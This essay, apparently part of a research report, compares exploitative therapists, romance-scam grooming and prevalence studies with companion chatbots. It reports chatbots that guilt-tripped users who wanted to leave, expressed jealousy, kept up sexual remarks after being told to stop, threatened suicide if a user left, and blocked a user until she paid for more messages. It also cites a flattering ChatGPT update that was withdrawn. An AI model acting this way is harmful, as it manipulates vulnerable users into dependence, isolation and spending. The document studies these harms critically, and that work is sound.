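The journalist Joe Nocera told the story of Marty Markowitz in his podcast *The Shrink Next Door*. Markowitz began treatment with the Manhattan psychiatrist Isaac Herschkopf in 1981, encouraged by his sister Phyllis. According to the entertainment site Cheat Sheet, he was grieving for his parents and overwhelmed by running the family's fabric business. He therefore came to Herschkopf with money, little confidence in handling it, and no parents to advise him.

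JTA's *A Shrink's Abuse Of Power?* summarised the podcast's account of the years that followed, in which Herschkopf isolated Markowitz from friends and family and discouraged him from pursuing possible marriage partners. At Herschkopf's suggestion, Markowitz removed Phyllis and her children from his will. The will came to name Herschkopf's wife and a charitable foundation that Herschkopf had created almost entirely with Markowitz's money. 27 East's *'The Shrink Next Door' Podcast Illuminates How A Psychiatrist Took Over His Patients' Lives* (2019) reported that Markowitz had not seen his sister for 27 years, on his psychiatrist's advice. Fox News reported that Herschkopf eventually became his only friend.

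Herschkopf also became president of the fabric company and used Markowitz's summer house as his own for 26 years. He held parties there for other patients, and guests thought Markowitz was the caretaker. Nocera's episode *The Last Straw* describes how Markowitz spent hundreds of hours typing Herschkopf's unpublished detective novels, memoirs and patient notes. By Markowitz's count, he also paid more than $3 million in fees.

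The relationship ended after Markowitz had a hernia operation in 2010 and Herschkopf did not visit or ask how he was. Bustle reports that Markowitz wrote Herschkopf and his wife out of his will as soon as he left hospital. He also took back the house and began speaking to his sister again. After 29 years, Markowitz may have stopped judging Herschkopf as a doctor, and so noticed a failure of friendship more readily than a breach of professional duty.

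Markowitz said he then spent more than a decade raising concerns with oversight bodies and professional groups. New York's health department brought charges in 2019, a month after the podcast aired. Bloomberg's *'Shrink Next Door' Doctor Is Ordered to Surrender New York License* reported that a state panel upheld all 16 charges in April 2021, including undue influence, fraudulent practice and gross negligence. The charges also covered two other patients, who had both rewritten their wills in favour of Herschkopf or his family. When one of them asked during a session whether she could name him in her will, he replied, "You wouldn't be the first person asking me to do that."

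Herschkopf argued that Markowitz and another patient had become business clients, and that psychiatric ethics in the 1980s allowed social and business relationships with patients. The panel rejected both defences. He appealed and lost later that year. According to Bloomberg, the review board wrote that he still believed he had acted appropriately.

The panel's findings are firm evidence of misconduct, but many of the more intimate details come from Markowitz. Nocera (Bloomberg, 2020) wrote that other former patients had told him very similar stories. More people came forward once the podcast was running, including a father who blamed Herschkopf for his children's estrangement from each other. These later accounts are weaker evidence because the podcast could have influenced how people remembered their experiences.

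### Brian Wilson and Eugene Landy

The psychologist Eugene Landy took charge of his patient's whole day. He called his method "24-hour therapy", according to the Los Angeles Times obituary *Eugene Landy, 71*. He first treated Brian Wilson, the Beach Boys' songwriter, in the 1970s, after drugs and phobias had wrecked Wilson's career. By 1988 he had been Wilson's nearly constant companion for five years, and saw his habits, fears and working life at first hand. The treatment had no fixed sessions, so nobody could notice a session running too long.

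In 1988 California's medical board tried to revoke Landy's licence. *Psychologist Accused*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported the board's allegation that he had also acted as Wilson's business manager, and that this had caused "severe emotional damage, psychological dependence and financial exploitation". *Inside The Twisted Story Of Eugene Landy*, a popular account from All That's Interesting, says that Wilson at one point named Landy in his will. It also quotes Wilson as saying that Landy did not like him to be in touch with his family too much because Landy thought it unhealthy. Landy had apparently presented this isolation as part of the treatment, much as Hartogs had done with sex.

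Wilson credited Landy with his recovery from drug abuse. If he was right, the same treatment both helped and exploited him, and his gratitude would have made the exploitation harder for him to see. Deseret News reported that Landy surrendered his licence in 1989 but admitted only one charge, unlawfully prescribing drugs to Wilson. The allegation of financial exploitation therefore has weaker official support than the findings against Herschkopf.

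The relationship continued after Landy lost his licence. He and Wilson set up a company called Brains & Genius and recorded an album that was never released. The Independent reported that a court order was needed in 1991 to keep Landy away from Wilson. Landy said he had stopped being Wilson's therapist in 1987, a defence similar to Herschkopf's claim about business clients. Gabbard's *Patient-Therapist Boundary Issues* (2005) gives a reason to distrust both defences. It argues that the transference returns at once if therapist and patient meet again, even years after treatment, so calling the relationship something else does not put them on an equal footing.

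### Predators and self-deceived helpers

Gabbard sorted offenders into four types after evaluating, treating or consulting with more than 150 therapists who had committed serious violations, sexual or otherwise.

The psychotic type is very rare. These therapists act on delusions caused by mania, schizophrenia or a similar disorder.

Predatory therapists exploit patients without guilt and usually have several victims. Some rise to lead professional organisations and come to think the ethics code no longer applies to them. They often insist that the patient agreed and even benefited. Gabbard thinks they should probably not return to practice.

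Lovesick therapists are usually involved with only one patient and may have no other history of misconduct. Many are going through a personal or professional crisis. They depend on the patient's love to sustain their self-esteem. Because they mistake their own needs for the patient's, they believe they are giving love when they are trying to get it. Some may say that they would have married the patient if they had met in other circumstances.

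In masochistic surrender, a therapist gives in to a demanding patient one request at a time. Such therapists often have excellent reputations and take pride in accepting cases that nobody else will treat. Typically, the patient can no longer afford treatment and the therapist stops charging. The therapist then takes calls in the middle of the night to talk the patient out of suicide, and later holds the patient during sessions because the patient demands it. When none of this helps, the therapist may have sex with the patient. The therapist sees each concession as a sacrifice that may save the patient's life.

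These types come from clinical impressions, and Gabbard says that some therapists do not fit any of them neatly. His sample may also include too few predators, since he considers evaluating therapists who deny the violation largely a waste of effort. The named cases are hard to classify from outside. The New York panel found that Herschkopf's misconduct involved several patients and that he showed little remorse, which matches Gabbard's description of the predatory type. Landy's wife said he had "lost sight of what was best for Eugene in his desire to help Brian", which sounds like a self-deceived helper, but she might have described him this way even if he were a predator.

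Therapists who deceive themselves matter as much as predators because looking for bad intentions will not catch them. Norris and colleagues say that violators are often unaware of exploiting anyone, as when a therapist employs a student patient and thinks of it as help with the cost of treatment. Gutheil and Brodsky (2008), in *Preventing Boundary Violations in Clinical Practice*, agree that some therapists are predators but consider conscientious professionals who get into difficulties far more common.

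A patient is also likely to find a sincere helper more convincing, because anyone who looks for signs of concern in a lovesick therapist will find real ones. So a chatbot isn't safe merely because neither it nor its designers mean any harm. Masochistic surrender may be the closest human parallel to sycophancy, since the patient keeps making demands and the therapist keeps giving in. The parallel is imperfect, because the therapist in Gabbard's account gives in for fear of losing the patient.

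### Grooming and the romance-scam script

Grooming means gradually building trust, dependence and secrecy so that a person comes to accept exploitation. Researchers have described it in detail for online romance scams, in which a swindler pretends to love someone and then asks for money. In *Love as Bait*, Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan (2025) compared ten earlier models of these scams and found that in most of them the scammer approaches the victim, manipulates them and then exploits them. They then used 50 studies to write a more detailed "crime script", a step-by-step account of a crime from preparation to aftermath.

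The script has nine scenes:

1. The scammer prepares a false identity and sometimes learns from a written playbook.
2. The scammer selects a target, or contacts large numbers of people at random.
3. The scammer makes contact, usually through a dating app or social media.
4. The conversation moves to a private channel, away from the platform's monitoring.
5. Grooming builds trust and emotional commitment, and isolates the target.
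6. The scammer asks for money, often a small sum at first.
7. The target pays.
8. When the money stops, the scammer may turn to threats or blackmail.
9. Afterwards, the scammer may try again, for instance by confessing to the fraud but claiming to have fallen in love.

In the grooming scene, scammers do many of the things exploitative therapists did. They set regular times to talk, emphasise what they have in common with the target, express love and send gifts. They may ask the target to keep the relationship secret from friends and family, supposedly to protect it from outside judgement. Some demand constant availability. A small first request, such as help with a plane ticket, tests the target's willingness and makes a larger one easier, much as the library books preceded the office cleaning.

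An exploitative therapist starts with most of what a scammer has to work for. Patients come on their own, already believing in the therapist's identity and good faith, and they explain their troubles because treatment requires it. Scammers have to search social media profiles for such information and then persuade the target to talk in private. The therapist also has less need to invent a reason for secrecy. Norris and colleagues mention a patient who knew something was wrong in her therapy but felt that it brought her closer to the therapist, because "We were in this together."

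The larger difference is that a romance scammer plans from the beginning to take money, whereas a lovesick or surrendering therapist may take every step without a plan. The sequence of steps is useful for describing what happened to the victim, but it is weak evidence of what the other party intended, because people with very different motives can behave similarly.

Scammers also return to earlier stages of the script. When a target becomes suspicious, they often go back to grooming, or they use guilt, silence or a threat to end the relationship. Clinical accounts usually describe therapists' conduct as worsening steadily, perhaps partly because people reconstruct the story once they know how it ended. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan warn that none of the ten earlier models included information directly from offenders, and that many victims never report the crime.

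### Cases chosen by their outcome

Clinicians, courts and journalists studied all of these therapists because the cases had ended badly. Kroll (2001), in *Boundary Violations*, accepts that smaller violations came first in most known cases of sexual misconduct, but he objects to inferring from this that such violations predict misconduct. To tell whether using first names or making a concerned phone call is a warning sign, researchers would need to know how many therapists do these things and never exploit anyone.

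Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of every 1,000 therapists exploit a patient, that all 20 began by using first names, and that another 480 use first names harmlessly. Of the 500 therapists who use first names, 20, or 4%, are exploiters, compared with 2% of all therapists. Using first names would therefore be a very poor reason to suspect a therapist, even though it doubles the likelihood that the therapist is an exploiter.

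Kroll also thinks that the boundaries are products of their time. Simon had proposed 11 guidelines, including that therapists should stay relatively neutral and anonymous and keep a stable fee policy. Kroll sees such rules as a conservative reaction to the freer therapies of the 1960s and 1970s, reinforced by fear of lawsuits. The rules can also do harm. He retells the case of a trainee analyst who stayed so neutral that he did not ask after a patient's seriously ill baby, and she left treatment. He also cites a study in which trauma patients were bothered much more by therapists' unexplained refusals to disclose or touch than by limited disclosure or non-sexual touch, though he notes that the study relied on the patients' own reports.

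Gutheil and Gabbard, two of the writers whose sequence Kroll attacked, had already made part of his case in *Misuses and Misunderstandings of Boundary Theory in Clinical and Regulatory Settings* (1998). The paper describes an internist whose patient, during a visit, sobbed over several deaths in her family. He telephoned that evening to see whether she was all right, and she reported him to the licensing board for calling her at home. Another board questioned a psychiatrist's conduct because a patient had asked him for a list of churches and the list he gave included his own. Gutheil and Gabbard still believe in the slippery slope, but they want boards to consider context, as clinicians do, and whether the act was repeated.

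Despite these criticisms, the sequence still describes how known cases developed, but it is a poor predictor of exploitation, especially in its early steps. Later steps are probably more informative, because a therapist may have many innocent reasons to call a grieving patient but hardly any to become the patient's heir. Kroll's advice to judge each act by its own harm, rather than by what it resembles, also works better for the later steps.

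The three named cases are also unusual in that a celebrated trial, a podcast and a famous patient made them known. Less conspicuous cases continue to occur. The California Board of Psychology's *Board Accepts Stipulated Surrender of Licenses* (2026) reports that one psychologist gave up a licence in March 2026 after allegations of an inappropriate business relationship with a patient. Such brief notices don't describe how the relationship developed, so the detailed histories come from a small and unrepresentative group of cases.

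### What to look for in a chatbot

The case histories suggest testable hypotheses about chatbots. If a chatbot escalates as these therapists did, the behaviours in the table below should become more common as a relationship lengthens, and should be more common with users who have revealed grief or loneliness. However, chatbots may not escalate gradually, since a companion app can offer pet names and romance on the first evening. Kroll's objection applies here too, because lawyers and journalists pick out conversations that ended badly. Researchers therefore need to compare those conversations with ordinary ones.

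Some exploitation would leave no trace in the conversation. Gutheil and Brodsky describe a therapist whose patient mentioned that her husband's company was transferring him to Los Angeles. The therapist inferred that the company's shares would rise, bought a large number of them, and was prosecuted for insider trading. Because this kind of exploitation needs no escalation, a company could profit from users' disclosures in a similar way while its chatbot behaved perfectly, and only examining the company's records would reveal it.

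The table sets out possible counterparts and says nothing about how often they occur.

| Step in the human cases | What it would look like in a chatbot | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| The therapist learns where the patient is vulnerable | It stores disclosures and uses them to influence the user | Close, if it has memory |
| First names | It adopts pet names or a more intimate tone | Weak, because many chatbots are informal from the start |
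| Personal talk | It describes troubles, feelings or a past of its own | Close in wording |
| Touch | It describes hugs or kisses in text | No physical counterpart |
| Meetings outside the office | It sends unprompted messages or encourages talk late at night | Partial, because it has no office or fixed hours |
| Meals and social events | It acts out a date in text | No real counterpart |
| Small favours | It asks for a little more time, information or money | Close, but the company benefits |
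| Control of money, property or work | It presses for purchases or steers the user's decisions | Partial; a chatbot cannot itself inherit a house or run a business |
| Removal of outsiders | It discourages contact with friends, relatives or professionals | Close |
| Secrecy | It asks the user not to tell anyone | Close |
| Exploitation presented as treatment | It says that whatever keeps the user attached is good for them | Close |
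| Sex | It engages in sexual role-play | No physical counterpart |
| Resistance to ending | It pleads or induces guilt when the user wants to leave | Close to the scam script |
| Private profit from disclosures | The company uses them against the user's interests | Close, but invisible in the conversation |

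## Surveys, disciplinary records and interviews with former patients

Researchers have surveyed therapists and patients, read disciplinary decisions and interviewed former patients to find out how common misconduct is and what usually happens to the patients. Most of this work is about sex, so the figures are a poor guide to how often therapists exploit patients for money, labour or companionship, which is closer to what a companion app could do. A survey about sex would have missed the case of Marty Markowitz, whose psychiatrist took over his house, his company and much of his money.

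### How many therapists admit to sex with a client

*Sex Between Therapists and Clients* (Pope, 2001) pooled eight national surveys of American psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers. Of the 5,148 therapists who answered anonymously, about 4.4% reported having had sex with at least one client. The rate was 7% among men and 1.5% among women.

| Year published | Profession | Return rate | Men reporting sex with a client | Women reporting sex with a client |
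|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Psychologists | 70% | 12.1% | 2.6% |
| 1979 | Psychologists | 48% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| 1986 | Psychologists | 58.5% | 9.4% | 2.5% |
| 1986 | Psychiatrists | 26% | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| 1987 | Psychologists | 46% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| 1988 | Psychologists | 39.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| 1989 | All three | 56.5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 1994 | Social workers | 45.3% | 3.6% | 0.5% |

In most of these surveys, about half the therapists or more did not reply, and those who had had sex with a client had a reason not to. If half replied and 4.4% of them reported sex with a client, but the rate was twice as high among those who didn't reply, the true rate would be 6.6%. Nobody knows whether the two groups differ by that much, or at all.

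The wording of the question matters at least as much. The 1977 figures leave out same-sex cases. In the 1987 survey, 14% of the men and 8% of the women reported having had sex with a former client, several times the rates in the table. A therapist can end treatment to start an affair, so a count that leaves out former clients may miss many relevant cases.

Pope calculated that reports fell each year by about 10% of the previous year's level, so a rate of 12% would drop to about 4% in ten years. After accounting for the year of the survey, he found no significant difference between the three professions.

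He suggests that therapists may have become more aware of the harm or more afraid of the penalties. But heavier penalties also make people less willing to confess, even anonymously. The rate among male psychologists also fell suspiciously fast, from 12% in the 1979 survey to 3.6% in the 1987 survey. Asking about "at least one client" seems to cover a whole career, so a psychologist who had sex with a client in 1975 should still have reported it in 1987. Retirements and new recruits could not easily explain such a fast drop. Some of the decline is probably real, but some must come from differences in candour, wording or who replied.

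Vesentini, Dewilde and colleagues (2022) write in *Dealing with sexual boundary violation in mental healthcare institutions by government policies* that 1 to 7% of mental health professionals reported starting a sexual relationship with a patient during their careers. They warn that this may be an underestimate.

Sexual attraction to clients is far more common than sex with them. In two of the surveys Pope describes, more than 80% of therapists had felt attracted to at least one client. Most of them evidently did not act on it, so attraction is a poor predictor of misconduct.

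### What patients report

Patients have less reason than therapists to hide misconduct, though some are ashamed of it and others do not regard it as misconduct. *#patientstoo* (Clemens, Brähler and Fegert, 2021) surveyed a representative sample of 2,503 people in Germany aged 14 or over. Interviewers visited them at home and gave each a questionnaire to fill in and seal in an envelope. Among the women, 4.5% reported sexual misconduct by a health professional, as did 1.4% of the men. This included harassment and unnecessary physical examinations with a sexual motive. For sexual contact alone, the figures were 2.2% of women and 0.8% of men.

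These rates cover every health profession. But of the 36 people who named the profession of the person they had sexual contact with, seven named a psychotherapist. That is a large share, given that only 7 to 10% of Germans have ever had psychotherapy. If the same was true of the sample, about 175 to 250 of its members had been in therapy, and seven cases would be roughly 3 to 4% of them, though seven cases are too few for a firm estimate.

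A second German study produced a much lower figure. Strauss, Gawlytta and colleagues (2021), in *Negative effects of psychotherapy*, screened 5,562 people and held telephone interviews with 244 who had been in therapy within the past six years. One person reported a sexual assault by the therapist. The paper's discussion section lists three sexual violations (1.2%), but this may be a mistake, since the results list one sexual assault, one physical assault and one breach of confidentiality.

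Clemens and colleagues asked about sexual contact at any time in a person's life, while Strauss and colleagues asked about recent therapy and used the word "assault". Someone who thought of the relationship as a love affair would probably not have called it assault, and might not have mentioned it to a stranger on the telephone.

Complaints about words were much more common than complaints about sex. Of the 244 patients, 16.8% felt violated by something the therapist said, 6.5% felt forced to do things they did not want to do, and 5.7% felt the therapist made fun of them. Some of these remarks may have been clumsy or even useful, since a therapist sometimes has to say unwelcome things. Still, these complaints are the most directly relevant to chatbots, which act on people mainly through words.

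### How badly patients fare afterwards

The most quoted figures on harm come from therapists who later treated the patients. In *Prior Therapist-Patient Sexual Involvement Among Patients Seen by Psychologists*, Pope and Vetter (1991) asked 1,320 licensed American psychologists by mail how many of their patients had been sexually involved with an earlier therapist. Half replied. Of the 647 who gave usable answers, 323 had seen at least one such patient, and together they reported 958 such patients.

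The psychologists believed that about 90% of these patients had been harmed. They said 11% had needed hospital treatment at least partly because of the sexual relationship, 14% had attempted suicide and 1% had died by suicide. Only 17% of the 866 harmed patients had recovered completely.

The psychologists answered for their patients, who were not questioned. They worked from memory and filled in a single page, so they had to decide for themselves what counted as sexual intimacy and as harm. Their judgments may have been biased in either direction. Pope and Vetter cite research in which therapists who had had sex with a patient were less likely to find harm in other therapists' patients. Psychologists appalled by a colleague's conduct might have been too quick to find harm.

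The effects of the relationship are also hard to separate from those of earlier trauma. About a third of the patients had experienced incest or other sexual abuse in childhood, and a tenth had been raped before the relationship. Pope and Vetter asked the psychologists to judge whether the relationship had contributed to hospital stays, but for suicide attempts they asked only for a count. The 14% is therefore not an estimate of how many attempts the relationship caused. According to Pope, suicide attempts are nevertheless more common among these patients than among other groups of patients.

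All 958 patients had gone back into treatment, which people in distress are more likely to do. Patients who felt fine afterwards are missing, and so are those who could never trust a therapist again. But even if for each of the 958 there was another patient who never saw a second therapist and suffered no harm, 45% of all the patients together would still have been harmed.

Sexual relationships that began after treatment ended were often harmful too. Among women, the psychologists reported harm in 95% of cases when sex began during treatment and in 80% when it began afterwards. For men the figures were 80% and 86%. Pope and Vetter could not explain this reversal and thought it might be an accident of the sample. These figures are some evidence against the defence, tried by both Landy and Herschkopf, that the person was no longer really a patient.

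The psychologists also judged that 42 other patients had made false allegations, about 4% of the 1,000 cases in which the question arose. This figure has the same weakness as the other figures, because a psychologist who wrongly disbelieved a patient would have counted a true allegation as false.

### Disciplinary records

Regulators have better evidence on each case, since they can question both sides, but they see few of the cases. Only 12% of the patients in Pope and Vetter's study had made a formal complaint, and the proportion may be lower among people who never return to therapy and have nobody to help them complain. Pope describes patients who wanted to report the therapist but also felt they had to protect him. Institutions also fail to report some cases. Vesentini and colleagues surveyed mental health institutions in Flanders, which must report confirmed incidents to a government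 agency. The psychiatric hospitals that replied had confirmed 12 incidents in three years, but the agency knew of only nine.

Searle (2019), in *Sexual Misconduct In Health And Social Care*, analysed 275 British disciplinary decisions from 2014 to 2016 on allegations of sexual misconduct by professionals, then excluded 43 in which the panel had not found the allegation proved. The remaining 232 concerned 81 doctors, 101 nurses and 50 members of allied professions, such as paramedics, social workers and clinical psychologists. About a quarter of the cases involved people in mental health roles, so most have little to do with psychotherapy.

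The offenders were men in 88% of cases. They targeted patients in 59% of cases and colleagues in 32%. Searle reports that 49% of cases involved vulnerable patients, such as the young, the infirm and those with mental health problems. That figure is doubtful, because the report gives a lower one for every profession: 32% for doctors, 24% for allied professionals and 44% for nurses. Searle also found that vulnerable patients appeared most often in cases where the offender had repeatedly targeted one person, much as in the long relationships described in the case histories.

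Searle also classified offenders' explanations using the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement, which describes how people avoid blaming themselves for acts they would otherwise condemn. About a third of the explanations were denials. Another third played down the harm or blamed the target. Doctors were more likely than the others to deny that anybody had been hurt. Nurses more often shifted responsibility to someone in authority, while doctors and allied professionals spread it among other people and circumstances.

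The therapists were speaking to a panel that could end their careers, so they had good reason to minimise what they had done, whatever they privately believed. We can't tell from the records whether a denial came from a calculating predator or from a therapist who sincerely thought it was love. Either way, the offender's word is poor evidence that the patient was unharmed. The same caution applies when a company defends its chatbot, and the company can also blame the training data, the user's settings or the model.

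### Patients who were happy at the time

If the offender is a poor witness, researchers can ask the patient, but the patient's answer depends heavily on when they ask. In *Therapist-client sex*, Somer and Saadon (1999) interviewed former clients whose therapists were mostly reputable psychologists working alone. The therapists had crossed boundaries gradually, and many of the clients had been sexually abused as children. Many remembered feeling pleasure during the affair and saw it as hurtful or exploitative only in retrospect.

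*Constructions of therapist-client sex* (2005) examined this change more closely by dividing 24 former patients into those who described a romance and those who described abuse. The romance group may have thought more highly of the therapist and the treatment from the start. During the relationship, they felt better than the abuse group and judged the therapist more kindly. In both later periods the study covered, the two groups were similar, and the well-being of both had deteriorated. The study concludes that a romantic story may protect a patient's feelings for a while.

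Both studies relied on memory. The relationships were already over when the 24 people described how they had felt before, during and after them, so what they had since learned or suffered may have coloured their memories. The researchers also looked for victims, so patients who remained happy with the relationship were unlikely to be included. Ordinary love affairs make people miserable when they end, too, and without a comparison group it is impossible to tell how much of the decline came from exploitation and how much from heartbreak.

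These weaknesses make it impossible to estimate how often happy patients change their minds, but a few credible accounts are enough to show that some people are content in a relationship they later consider exploitative. This is also psychologically plausible, because a therapist who wants to keep a patient attached has to provide something the patient values, such as attention or the feeling of being special. The patient's contentment may make the exploitation possible.

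### What satisfaction can show

Even in ordinary therapy, patients' opinion of the relationship is only loosely related to how the treatment affects them. On average, 88.6% of Strauss and colleagues' patients agreed with statements describing a good therapeutic alliance, yet 56.6% reported at least one negative effect of the treatment. Patients who rated the relationship lower tended to report more negative effects, but the correlation was only −0.38, so differences in the ratings account for about 15% of the variation in the number of effects. Many of these effects are compatible with good treatment, since the most common was the return of unpleasant memories, so reporting one doesn't prove that the therapy was bad.

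The more often exploited people say they are satisfied, the less that answer should reassure us. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a therapist exploits 4% of a group of patients, and that 70% of those patients say they are satisfied, compared with 90% of the others. The chance that a patient is being exploited falls from 4% to about 3% if she says she is satisfied, and rises to 11% if she says she is dissatisfied. A complaint would then be much more informative than praise, although most complaints would still come from patients who were not being exploited.

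Good reviews and renewed subscriptions show that people like a companion app, which matters, but both would look much the same if the app were exploiting some of its most devoted users. Developers and researchers would learn more by following people who leave as well as those who stay, and checking what they spent and whether they saw less of their friends. Even then, someone who misses a companion may be grieving for it without having been wronged.

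Taken too far, this reasoning lets a researcher disregard whatever people say about their own lives. Clemens and colleagues asked patients who had been adults at the time whether they had consented to the sexual contact, and more than half said yes. The researchers hold that such contact can never be consensual. They suggest that these patients did not understand the special nature of the relationship, or wanted to avoid feeling afraid and powerless, though they allow that some may have known the professional before treatment began. Any of these explanations may be right in a particular case. But if complaints prove harm and contentment is a symptom of it, nothing a patient says could be evidence that a relationship was harmless.

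Psychiatrists have reason to be wary of this habit, since Renatus Hartogs told a jury that Julie Roy could not distinguish fantasy from reality. Being disregarded can also be part of the injury. *How Does Therapy Harm?* (Curran, Parry and colleagues, 2019) combined 32 research studies with 27 sources of patients' own testimony, such as blogs and articles. In these accounts, patients linked bad therapy to feeling silenced, devalued and disempowered, often by a rigid or controlling therapist. The team chose accounts for their detail, so they show how therapy can go wrong but not how often. Telling a contented chatbot user that she is a victim who can't see it would mean treating her in a way these patients found harmful.

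A user knows best whether a chatbot comforts her, and she usually knows whether she would rather spend the evening some other way. But she can't see whether the company has trained it to discourage her from leaving, or how it uses what she has disclosed. Similarly, Roy knew what she felt, but Hartogs controlled what she knew about transference. Investigators can examine the company's conduct without overruling the user's account of her own feelings.

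A protective rule can be justified even if it covers some people who would not be harmed without it. Pope and Vetter accepted that some patients might be unharmed by a sexual relationship with a therapist, but still defended the prohibition by comparing it to the law against drunk driving, which is reasonable even though most drunk drivers get home without hitting anything. The comparison works because neither drivers nor therapists lose much by obeying. Contented users would lose far more from a ban on affectionate chatbots, so it would need stronger evidence of harm.

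### A million therapists and one model

Prevalence figures for therapists also rest on the assumption that offenders mostly act separately, which is untrue of chatbots. A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows why this matters.

Imagine 100 million patients divided equally among a million therapists. Each therapist independently has a 4% chance of being an exploiter, and every exploiter exploits two of their 100 patients. On average, there will be 40,000 exploiters and 80,000 victims. Because there are so many independent therapists, chance hardly changes the total, and the number of victims will fall between about 79,200 and 80,800 in 95% of cases.

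In another hypothetical case, the same 100 million people all use one chatbot model. There is a 4% chance that training has given it a fault that leads it to exploit users for the company's benefit. If so, every copy has the fault, and the model exploits 2% of its users, the same proportion as an exploitative therapist. The average number of victims is again 80,000 (4% of two million), but the actual number is either zero, with a 96% chance, or two million, with a 4% chance.

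The two systems are equally harmful on average, but they need different precautions. A profession with a million members will almost certainly have some offenders every year, so it needs a permanent way of dealing with them. A single model may cause no trouble for years, but that record would be weak evidence about the next version.

A shared fault is also easier to find and repair. Investigators who examined 500 randomly chosen users of the faulty model could expect to find about ten victims, and the chance of finding none would be less than one in 20,000. Correcting the model would then protect all its users, whereas removing one exploitative therapist protects only that therapist's patients. OpenAI made this kind of repair when it withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users.

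This advantage depends on the fault being fairly common and on investigators recognising exploitation. Contented users may not help them recognise it. If the fault affected only one user in 100,000, perhaps people in an unusual state of grief, it would still have 1,000 victims. A random check of 500 users would miss it 99.5% of the time, so investigators would have to look specifically at the people most likely to be affected.

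Neither half of the example is entirely realistic. Therapists who share a teacher or a bad theory may make the same mistakes, and a supervisor who ignores warnings can let several offenders continue. Copies of a model can behave differently because each responds to a different user and has its own memories and settings. A company could reduce the risk of a shared fault by releasing each new version to a small group first and following those users long enough to see whether they become dependent. That could take months for the slower kinds of harm in the clinical record.

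## Observation of chatbots in use: interviews, conversation logs and lawsuits

Researchers have studied chatbots in use by interviewing users, reading their public posts and analysing conversation logs. Families and state governments have described other conversations in lawsuits. Much of this material comes from people who already believed that a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them, so, like the therapist case histories, it shows what can happen but rarely how often. Anthropic's study of Claude is the main exception, because it began with ordinary conversations.

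### What young adults said about their AI partners

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* is based on interviews with 16 people who had a romantic relationship with a chatbot as young adults. Ten of the relationships were ongoing. Six participants had formed theirs with a general assistant, such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek, and the others used companion or character apps. The researchers found participants through Reddit, RedNote, Discord and people's public posts, and interviewed each for about an hour. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. The researchers looked for recurring themes in this material without starting from a fixed list.

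Several companion chatbots asked their users for care. When one man told his chatbot that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. A woman who told her chatbot each morning that she loved it said it kept asking whether she meant it. The therapists Gabbard describes as lovesick put patients in a similar position, because the therapists' self-esteem depends on the patient's love.

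Some companions also made it harder for users to leave. After finishing an exam, a woman decided to delete her Replika, but its farewell made her doubt the decision. When she logged in again several years later, for the study, it told her it had missed her. Other researchers have audited such farewells across companion apps.

Another woman's companion chatbot expressed jealousy of her real boyfriend. It responded a little better when she started calling the boyfriend her best friend instead. While she was visiting him, it sent notifications to her phone asking why she was with someone else, and told her, "I could be better."

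Two women complained about sexual talk. One said her companion turned every subject to sex and, when she objected, answered that this was part of its nature. But one man had chosen an app because it would make explicit pictures.

The clearest link between a chatbot's behaviour and payment came from a woman whose AI boyfriend would block her when they quarrelled. Winning him back used up her free daily messages, and then she had to pay for more. A therapist who provoked a quarrel and charged for the extra sessions needed to settle it would be exploiting the patient. But any long conversation uses up a message allowance, so her account can't show whether the company intended the quarrels to raise revenue.

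The same companions could also encourage and comfort their users. The one that made its user doubt her decision to leave had also told her it might be good for her to go out and talk to people, though it added that she would always have it. Another participant felt lonely on a trip until her companion recommended a local restaurant and claimed to have eaten there on business, which comforted her even though she knew the story was invented.

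The researchers conclude that AI companions "are designed to hold onto their users". They call the methods relationship-based deceptive patterns, which are interface features that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships for the product's benefit. The interviews are much stronger evidence that the chatbots behave this way than that they were designed to, because neither the participants nor the researchers could see the chatbots' instructions or training.

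The participants also chose which excerpts to share, and a few had already posted about their relationships. People with a dramatic story may have been more willing to take part, while others may have stayed away out of embarrassment. The study had no comparison group of casual users.

### One relationship coded against the therapy cases

One of the 16 gave an account detailed enough to compare with the steps found in the therapist cases. She was 21 and had a relationship of three to six months with a character on Character.AI, where users create characters for others to talk to. The character was based on a mentally ill figure from a book she did not know, and he seemed like a gentleman at first.

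| Step in the therapist cases | What she reported | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Learning where she was vulnerable | Nothing | Not reported |
| A more intimate tone | He called her the most important person in his life and more or less proposed | Present |
| Talk of his own troubles | He said he could not control himself, and later threatened suicide | Partly present |
| Touch | Nothing specific | Not reported |
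| Contact outside the usual setting | Nothing | Not reported |
| Meals and social events | They acted out dinners and a trip to a playground, and he brought home imaginary gifts | Present |
| Small favours | Nothing | Not reported |
| Control of money, property or work | He told her to change her dress, but the account mentions no pressure about money or work | Partly present |
| Removal of outsiders | He said the dress would attract attention at a party, but did not tell her to stay at home | Partly present |
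| Secrecy | Nothing | Not reported |
| Exploitation presented as treatment | Nothing | Not reported |
| Sex | He made sexual remarks, apologised when she told him to stop, and then started again | Present |
| Resistance to ending | He said he would kill himself if she left | Present |
| Private profit from disclosures | An interview could not reveal this | Unknown |

Four of the 14 steps are clearly present and three are partly present. Another reader might code the remark about the dress differently. The interviewee may also have left things out, since the researchers were not asking about these steps.

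The missing steps are mostly those that depend on a professional role. Hartogs and Freeman presented what they did as treatment, and Herschkopf used his patient's trust to get control of a company and a house. The character did nothing similar. He also called her an idiot and told her she was overreacting, which the table doesn't cover. Overall, he behaves more like an abusive boyfriend than an exploitative therapist.

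Her account also can't establish gradual escalation. She said he became more possessive as the relationship went on, but not when the proposal or the sexual remarks occurred. To see whether one behavior led to another, a researcher would need the full, dated conversation.

Of the four possible sources of exploitation, training best explains this case. A model that has learned to stay in character will play a jealous, unstable man if the character's description calls for one, and this one kept doing so after the user told it to stop. The character's writer shaped his personality, but nothing suggests the writer wanted to harm the user or gained from it. The suicide threat is not evidence that the model had a goal of its own, because such threats are common in fiction.

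Commercial aims may also have played a part. Character.AI stood to benefit if she stayed, and it could have prevented the model from threatening suicide to keep a user. But there is no report that she paid anything or that the company wanted such threats. The threat frightened her enough to put her off AI relationships, so her story is good evidence of harm, but it is only weak evidence of exploitation. The woman whose quarrels ended at a paywall is a more likely case of commercial exploitation.

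### A strong bond without shared goals

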